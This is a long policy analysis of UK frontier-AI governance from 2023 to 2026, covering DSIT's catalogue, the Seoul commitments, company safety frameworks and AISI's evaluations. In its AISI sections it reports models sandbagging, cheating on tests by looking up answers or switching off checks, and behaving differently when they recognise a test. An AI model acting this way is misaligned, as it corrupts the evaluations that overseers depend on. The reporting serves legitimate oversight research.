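No regulator, court or contract is known to have relied on the catalogue. Regulators have not done so mainly because none was responsible for deciding, for example, whether a developer had tested a model properly before releasing it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain still regulated only the use of AI, not the development of frontier models. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

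Regulators with powers over particular uses of AI are writing their own guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making that could carry weight as evidence in enforcement, according to the law firm Ashurst. The Financial Conduct Authority has asked companies for views before it publishes examples of good and poor practice, as Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* reported in 2026. Neither project is mainly about how companies train and release frontier models, but both regulators can act against companies that fall short.

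The lack of known contracts is weaker evidence, because most commercial contracts are confidential. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow some of DSIT's practices, and an insurer could make them a condition of cover. The developer would then be contractually bound to follow them, whatever the government had said about their status. But the bank's lawyers would first have to rewrite many of them, since a promise to give evaluators access "where possible" would be difficult to enforce.

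## From a voluntary list to company commitments, 2024 to 2026

DSIT wrote in October 2023 that the catalogue would need regular updating. A little over three months later, ministers promised a new version, but it never appeared. The government instead obtained commitments from companies at the next summit, in Seoul, and people began checking developers against the safety frameworks that followed.

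### The missing update

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its White Paper, the UK government said it would encourage companies to develop their safety and scaling policies during 2024 and, as part of that work, update the "emerging processes guide" by the end of the year. It repeated the promise in a passage on labelling AI-generated content and in its list of plans for 2024. The list promises "an update on" the guide, which might only mean a progress report, but the other two passages clearly mean a revised guide.

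In January 2026 the UK government's web page for the document still showed only one date in its history, 27 October 2023, and carried a notice that the document came from the Sunak government. Ministers do not seem to have told Parliament why they never published the update. The most likely explanation is the general election of July 2024, because the new government had promised binding rules and had little reason to revise its predecessor's voluntary list.

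The lapse mattered because ministers had said in the same response that they would consider binding rules only if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. A current list of practices would have given them a standard for judging this. They also warned that intense competition might pull companies away from the public interest, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to manage if more companies built highly capable systems.

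### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The sixteen included all seven companies that had answered the Technology Secretary in 2023. Four more companies joined later.

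Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one.

| Subject | 2023 catalogue | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A menu for developers to consider | Promises by named companies, with a deadline for publishing a framework |
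| Risk assessment | Before training and before release | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Thresholds | Testable observations that different observers would agree on, with lower buffers | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples, and monitoring of how close a model is |
| Halting | Prepare to pause, and take certain steps only with agreed safeguards in place | Do not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds |
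| Telling governments | Notify them when a model meets a threshold and again before release | Share details that are unsuitable for publication with trusted bodies, including home governments, as appropriate |
| Outside scrutiny | Detailed advice on evaluators' access | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all |
| Misuse monitoring and training data | Ten practices | No separate commitments |

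The Seoul signatories' promise on halting is much firmer than anything in the catalogue. DSIT had asked developers to prepare for a pause, whereas the signatories said that in the extreme case they would not build the model.

The companies also reaffirmed existing practices, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. These include red teaming, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, and research on societal risks. The list is essentially the White House list of July 2023, including the promise to build AI for the world's greatest challenges, which DSIT had dropped. The two processes that DSIT had added to the White House list, on misuse and training data, have no section of their own.

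The Seoul text calls these "current best practices". Seven months earlier, DSIT had written that best practices for frontier AI safety did not yet exist. Little had happened in between to settle which practices worked, so the new label probably reflects the number of companies willing to sign more than the strength of the evidence.

Several of the commitments have generous exceptions. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discussed two of them. Companies assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and they can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. DSIT's catalogue had answered Belfield's question in some detail by listing what governments should learn before a training run starts, but the Seoul text has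 no such list.

The promise to halt has a similar weakness. A company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them, so it could keep the promise by setting a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

The government's follow-up concentrated on the Seoul commitments. AISI organised a conference on how to carry them out, with sessions on who should set thresholds, what level of security different models need, and how companies can tell whether their safeguards are adequate. DSIT had left all of these questions open in 2023.

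MPs' questions were also about the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 one MP asked whether ministers would talk to Google about its compliance. Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was still talking to the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Five days later Clark gave almost the same reply when asked how the government would make sure every signatory honoured its promises, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Neither answer mentioned any consequence for a company that broke its commitments.

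### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one by the Seoul summit. The other nine are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection is the only company that answered the UK government's 2023 request but did not go on to publish a framework.

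The idea also spread beyond the signatories. Pistillo noted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) that 17 Chinese developers had made separate voluntary commitments, which included defining baselines for safety risks and managing those risks throughout development and use.

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research. Only seven explain how the company will draw out a model's full abilities during testing, although a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

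METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six frameworks have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither. All of these companies had promised at Seoul to halt both in the extreme case, so half of the published frameworks leave out at least part of the most important commitment.

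### How much the frameworks commit companies to

METR recorded whether an element was present, without grading it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, revised in 2026, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much each framework commits a company to. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

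A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published a reason and a suggested improvement for each score.

The table combines SaferAI's overall scores with METR's findings on halting.

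| Company | Overall score | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
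| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The median is 18%. The six frameworks with both kinds of halting condition also have the six highest scores, probably because longer, more detailed documents tend to include more of everything.

These scores are far lower than the Leverhulme Centre's in 2023, when Anthropic earned 82%, but the two reviews used different standards, so the difference doesn't show that companies got worse. The Leverhulme reviewers used DSIT's list, which drew partly on what companies already did. SaferAI deliberately used a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A more useful comparison is with the 54% a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. Most companies could therefore triple their scores without inventing anything. The largest gap is in governance, where the typical score is 20% and a company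 that copied its peers would get 75%.

The assessment found that none of the twelve companies says how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. No company sets a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, even though DSIT had wanted evaluators to be free to share most of their results.

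SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so a careless company with a good document can outscore a careful company with a vague one. This helps explain why Meta, which came last of six in 2023, now finished just ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta describes specific ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relies more on words like "may". Meta's decision to publish its weights also no longer counts against it under many separate practices, as it did in 2023. A company can also earn marks for thresholds that are far too high. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which finished third.

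xAI is a good example of the difference between a document and what a company does. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results.

### The promise to pause

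No company scored more than 50% for having a clear policy to stop when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI's score is surprising, because xAI says only in its framework that it "may temporarily" shut a system down, and METR did not count the framework as having any conditions for halting development. Wording this loose can lead two careful readers to opposite conclusions about whether a company has promised to stop.

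Anthropic's promise was the oldest and clearest. In 2023 the company wrote that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, kept a commitment to pause training of more capable models and, as a last resort, to withdraw a released model. But Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, because it could not yet predict capabilities confidently enough.

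Later revisions made a pause less likely without changing the promise itself. In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, so Anthropic needed less security before it could proceed. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already created a similar danger without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

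By early 2026 models were close to the thresholds. On 10 February Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

Version 3.0 no longer required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic moved its views on what safety would require of the whole industry into a section of recommendations, and addressed commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix. It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports covering its released models, with provision for outside review. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more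 transparent.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic said it dropped the clause because of competition and the lack of effective regulation. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

This is a serious argument, and it isn't new. METR had allowed an exception for it in 2023, but only in extreme cases. Anthropic used competition as a reason to have no general obligation to pause, rather than as an exception for emergencies. It also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one just as it was becoming more likely to apply.

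The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. The change also raised the question of why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. The Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that frameworks like Anthropic's had become a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU, so a change to the original affects more than one company.

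In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it, and a promise that a company no longer intends to keep gives the public false reassurance. Outsiders may also learn more from the Risk Reports than they did from the old policy. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the review of these reports by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The same month, in version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Events later in 2026 showed that a company can pause without having promised to, but the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

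Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they gave public reasons, which it did. If that is enough, even the firmest commitment in the Seoul text was always weak, because a company could depart from it by publicly explaining why.

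OpenAI's promise changed less. In December 2023 it promised to stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical. Version 2, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too.

OpenAI kept the duty to halt development at Critical, so its written commitment is stronger than the one in Anthropic's third version. But "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the company's judgement, and OpenAI's leaders can decide without waiting for their internal safety advisers, although a board committee can overrule the leaders. As in Anthropic's second version, OpenAI can also judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. SaferAI's researchers warned that such clauses could let the whole industry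 lower its standards, with each company pointing to the others.

Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise. Under its first framework, in May 2024, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other precautions, such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the second version, in February 2025, its response plan might include a hold. METR still counted version 3.0, from September 2025, among the frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but SaferAI gave Google DeepMind no more than 25% for its policy on stopping. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also kept thresholds for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, but the company called these exploratory and did not say how much of this risk it would accept.

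The commitment to pause grew stronger until May 2024 and has weakened since. DSIT asked companies to prepare for a pause, and the Seoul signatories promised to stop. The frameworks meant to put this into practice added discretion and comparisons with competitors, and Anthropic, which had introduced the idea, then dropped its general obligation to pause. DSIT's scaling process had not ruled out raising a threshold at an inconvenient moment, and Anthropic's change showed that a company with a voluntary policy can go further and remove the consequence of crossing one.

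### What the catalogue caused

The order of events doesn't support giving the catalogue much of the credit for the Seoul commitments or the twelve frameworks. METR introduced the idea of a scaling policy, and Anthropic adopted one five weeks before DSIT published the catalogue. OpenAI had announced its own policy, and Google DeepMind had described a scheme it was exploring, in their replies to the minister's letter. These three companies would very probably have published frameworks without the catalogue.

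The other nine all published their frameworks after Seoul, where companies had accepted a public deadline. Several had shown little sign of writing one before, including Amazon and Meta, which had scored poorly on scaling in 2023. The deadline seems to have made a difference, though six signatories ignored it without penalty. Legal duties to publish frameworks soon gave the largest developers another reason to have one.

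It is less certain how much the catalogue contributed to the Seoul commitments. The same department worked on both, and the central Seoul commitments closely follow the order of DSIT's scaling process, from risk assessment through thresholds and safeguards to halting and accountability. Officials who wrote that process in autumn 2023 would naturally have reused it. But they could have found the same sequence in METR's proposal or Anthropic's policy, and by May 2024 the companies they were negotiating with had their own versions.

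The catalogue's more distinctive ideas help separate its influence from that of other sources. DSIT's own additions, on misuse and training data, got no separate commitments at Seoul. Neither did its detailed advice on evaluators' access, its list of what governments should learn before training, or its idea of near-miss reports. METR, Anthropic and the White House had already put forward most of the ideas that did become commitments. The catalogue may have helped make those ideas respectable to governments, but that contribution is difficult to measure.

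The document's wording did last in one place, DSIT's standard that different observers should agree on whether a model had met a threshold. Pistillo cited it in 2025 while reviewing complaints that company frameworks were too vague for outsiders to check. OpenAI's first framework, for example, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about what that meant. Pistillo proposed replacing such thresholds with a standard list of the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, drawn up by standards bodies instead of by each company. No developer had fully met DSIT's standard, but critics could use it to explain clearly what was wrong with the frameworks.

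## What the AI Security Institute added

In 2023 DSIT told developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to explain why a training run was safe enough, but gave little advice on how to do either. AISI has since worked out methods for several of the practices in the document. It has done a great deal of work on evaluation, some useful work on safeguards and training data, and almost none on labelling AI-generated content.

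### Tests before release and shared software

AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. Its first technical results, published in May, covered models' abilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and their performance as agents, meaning systems that use tools and carry out a series of steps on their own. It then published joint reports with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

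Both joint reports came out after the models did. The companies could consider the findings when deciding whether to release, but nobody else could use them to question the decision. DSIT had asked for outside testing before release but had not said when the results should become public.

AISI's most widely useful contribution is probably Inspect, the testing software it made freely available in April 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that gives them to the model, and a scorer that marks the answers, sometimes with the help of a second model. The solver can be a single prompt, a longer conversation, or a set-up in which the model uses tools. Because the parts are separate, a tester can change one and keep the others. For example, to measure how much a web browser helps a model, a tester can run the same questions with and without the browser and mark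 the answers the same way.

In November 2024 AISI added a library of dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025 it added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers where an agent can't damage anything else.

DSIT wanted observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met a risk threshold. Testers often disagree because they asked slightly different questions or marked the answers differently. Shared software removes that cause of disagreement, but it doesn't help testers agree on what score is dangerous.

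### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Safety cases are meant to give developers a way to get from test scores to decisions. In August 2024, AISI said it would sketch some, mainly for models more advanced than any that then existed. That November it published a template for the simplest kind of argument, that a model can't do something dangerous at all. The template used cyberattacks as its example and covered only part of a full safety case.

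The developer starts with the broad claim that the model's cyber abilities don't pose an unacceptable risk, then breaks it into narrower claims until each one is small enough to support with evidence. The table shows one such argument for an invented model.

| Step | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List the ways the model could contribute to serious harm | A criminal with little training uses it to break into a hospital's network | The list leaves out an important route, such as a skilled group using the model to work faster |
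| Choose test tasks that the model would have to manage for that harm to happen | Moving from one computer to another in a simulated network | The model fails the task but helps in another way, for instance by writing an email that tricks staff into giving up their passwords |
| Set the test conditions | The model has hacking tools, plenty of computing power and no training to refuse | A real attacker has more computing power or better prompts than the testers |
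| Compare the results with a limit set beforehand | The model completes 1 task out of 40 | The sample is too small, or the model held back |

The argument depends on the tasks being easier than the real attack. A model that can't move between two computers in a simple simulation is unlikely to take over a hospital, but a model that fails a task harder than the real attack might still be dangerous. The tasks must also be ones an attacker can't avoid, which is hard to establish because attackers can be inventive.

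A model that completes 1 task out of 40 could have a true success rate as high as about 13%. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often people would attempt such tasks and how much damage each success would do, and the test measures neither.

AISI's later research makes the third step look especially weak. Testers normally cap the computing power an agent may use, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both the measured capability of models and how difficult a task agents could solve. A low cap could therefore help a developer show that its model lacks an ability. As for the fourth step, a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting it.

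Even a sound argument of this kind holds only for a limited time. Better tools or fine-tuning can give an existing model abilities it lacked during testing, so the developer has to repeat the tests. Once the model starts completing the tasks, the developer needs an argument based on safeguards instead.

### Judging safeguards against misuse

AISI published a set of principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. DSIT had told developers to assess residual risk but had not said what evidence would show that the safeguards were good enough.

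Under AISI's principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, including who they must stop and from doing what. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to keep checking them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirements first makes it harder for the developer to adjust them later to fit its test results.

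In May 2025 AISI published an example safety case that links this evidence to a decision. An imaginary developer hires red teamers to try to get past its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then uses that measurement in a model of how many people would attempt a harmful project, how many would give up, and how much the AI would help the rest.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people a month want to use a model for a certain crime. Getting past its safeguards takes about 40 hours, and the developer estimates that 10 of the 100 would persist that long. Then someone posts a method online that works for everyone within minutes, and the developer takes three days to block it. If the attempts are spread evenly over a 30-day month, all 10 people who try during those three days get past the safeguards, along with 9 of the 90 who try on the other days, so the monthly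 total rises from 10 to 19.

So three bad days nearly double the number of successful attackers, and a developer that tested its safeguards only before release would not know. This supports AISI's emphasis on checking safeguards after release. It also gives a developer some basis for deciding how quickly to respond to a new jailbreak, a question DSIT had left open.

The weak point is the estimate that 10 people in 100 would persist. Red teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes them, but nobody has good data on how patient criminals are, and paid testers may be more or less determined than real attackers. If the true figure were 30, three times as many people would get through in an ordinary month, but the written safety case would look much the same. The example does state this guess openly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

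Companies have shown little sign so far of adopting the main idea. None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI reviewed sets a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, although several companies wrote theirs before AISI published its principles or soon afterwards.

### Adapting software disclosure to AI

DSIT had said that the software industry's way of handling reported flaws doesn't transfer directly to AI models. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined how much of it could transfer, focusing on reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The NCSC was an obvious partner because it had long experience with ordinary software flaws.

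The usual procedure is harder to follow for reports about AI safeguards, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the company may not be able to reproduce the problem on the first try. A useful report would therefore give the model version, the number of attempts and how many worked.

The reports are also harder to rank. A method that gets past the safeguards three times in ten could be trivial if the model has little dangerous information to give, and very serious if the model can attack a company network. Judging how serious a flaw is therefore requires an evaluation of the model's capabilities, which a different team has usually carried out. After a fix, the company has to test variations on the original prompt, since a filter that blocks one wording may let through a close paraphrase.

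Private reporting is still useful, because a company benefits from hearing about a flaw before criminals do and a researcher needs somebody to send it to. Later in the same month, AISI described its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. A government institute with a standing arrangement can reach those companies much more easily than an independent researcher can.

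### International guidance for outside evaluators

AISI's advice on testing reached a wider group in July 2026 through an international network of institutes. The network was founded in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego, it replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

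*Best Practice* (2026) is the first guidance document from the NAAIMES network, whose members wrote it for outside evaluators. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended readers as organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

An evaluator first decides why it is running a test, then defines what it wants to measure, then checks that the test measures it. Many existing tests are too easy for the best models, so they no longer distinguish between strong models. On fairness, the network says evaluators should always mark different models in the same way, but may need to prompt them differently to find out the most each model can do.

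NAAIMES is most specific in its advice on that search for the best performance, which comes largely from a protocol AISI published in 2025. Evaluators should divide the test questions into three groups. They use perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test.

The split matters because trying many prompts and reporting the best score exaggerates a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The best prompt could easily score above 60% by luck alone. Testing that prompt on a fresh set of questions removes this bias.

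Holding back questions makes the final score less precise. If a quarter of 200 questions are held back, the final score rests on 50, and a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 if all 200 were used. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each group usually matters more than the share. A small test may not have enough questions for both groups.

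Evaluators should also keep full records of what the model received and produced, note whether its safeguards were on, and read samples of the transcripts. The transcripts can show whether a model looked up the answers online or switched off a check it was failing. AISI had found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations that July. Other models may behave differently because they recognise a test, and they may do so without mentioning it.

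The main disappointment is the guidance's narrow scope. It covers tests that a computer can mark, mostly question sets. It leaves out agents, red teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people, though it refers readers to other work on some of these. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results. DSIT's evaluation process had asked for several of these, including tests of whether a model might act against its users' wishes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the members began with the kind of test that new evaluators will probably run first, and that they plan to give more attention to agents next.

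The phrase "best practice" is better justified here than it was in the Seoul commitments, because institutes that run these tests agreed on the contents. But the members left open whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. An evaluator with a small budget needs to know that, as would a regulator who wanted to rely on the evaluator's results. In a companion post, the French institute suggested that evaluators with few resources start with light tests and go further only where they find a signal.

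### Does removing dangerous training data last?

DSIT had recommended removing harmful material from training data, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. AISI has helped test twice whether this works, and the results seem to conflict.

In the first study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of language models. The models performed as well as before on general tasks but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The University of Oxford carried out the research with AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI. In Oxford's press release (2025), Stephen Casper of AISI said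 the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

The second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), used specialised models called protein language models. These learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The researchers trained versions of one, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

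For each size they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. Their broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The researchers then tested them on three tasks, for viral and non-viral proteins separately:

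- filling in hidden amino acids in a sequence
- predicting the effects of mutations
- predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other

Models trained without viral proteins did worse on those proteins than unfiltered models, especially at the larger sizes, and about as well on almost everything else. On the mutation task, the filtered models gained only about 36% as much skill on viral proteins between the smallest and largest sizes as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% figure is rough, with a margin of 13% to 60%, and most of the loss on this task came from a single family of viruses.

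The protection did not last when Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the missing sequences. Almost all of the lost performance came back, at a computing cost of under $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and on one task it was roughly three to six times as high at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Much larger models might therefore be expensive to restore, but no model in the study was big enough to test that.

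The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Maiwald and colleagues calculated that even the further training in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 at current prices, provided the attacker already had suitable data. The 10,000 steps sounded impressive because filtering takes far more work to undo than refusal training does. For some subjects, getting suitable data is a bigger obstacle than the cost, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

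The second study has several limitations. The researchers trained each model only once and used one family of models, which was already relatively weak on viral proteins. They measured how well the models made predictions, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm. They also trained the models for less time than ESM-2's developers did, and longer training might have increased the effect of filtering.

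Even so, the result matters for decisions about publishing weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release. Filtering alone is a poor justification for releasing models like these. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because the models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it and did not readily generalise from other families.

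### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy test

AISI's most striking public result in cyber evaluation came in December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for a model to find, so the model had to discover its own way in.

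AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools as needed, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. This is an inefficient way to track progress, because the range took five months to build and did not challenge the first strong model to attempt it.

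The test conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Nobody defended the network during the attacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for this purpose, and DSIT had asked developers to let evaluators do it. But the setup error makes the runs weaker evidence about an attacker starting from the position AISI had planned. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access was not enough on its own. Chance isn't a good explanation either, since 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

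The results matter for OpenAI's own risk rating. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if, without human help, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and later classified the model as Critical.

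The company's published evidence fits the first description best. SecurityWeek reported that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws by itself, escaped a browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a well-protected operating system. Zero Energy fits the second description, because the models had to work out an attack on a whole network. AISI concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. This is better evidence than more company tests would have been, because AISI is an outside body and used a test OpenAI hadn't designed.

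The results still come from one simulated network, whereas OpenAI's definition refers to multiple targets and, in its first description, to real-world systems. The results also don't show how the models would do against a network that people are monitoring. But a developer deciding on precautions shouldn't wait for proof that its model can beat an alert defender. DSIT had advised conservative thresholds, and treating both models as Critical on this evidence follows that advice.

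The results also mean that OpenAI can't use the argument in AISI's 2024 template for these two models, at least for cyberattacks, because it can't say that they lack the ability. The case for releasing them therefore has to rest on safeguards, and the Critical rating required extra ones before release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in the company's own testing, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in 12 still succeeded. AISI's support for the rating indicates how dangerous the models could be without safeguards, but doesn't mean that AISI judged the safeguards good enough.

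The timing followed the pattern of 2024. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI announced the Critical rating when it launched the model later that month. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

### What depends on the companies' consent

AISI could run this test only because OpenAI gave it an unreleased model without safeguards. No British law required OpenAI to do so. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It has also expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind and signed one with Microsoft. At most, a company would be breaking a promise if it refused AISI access or allowed much less testing time than AISI wanted.

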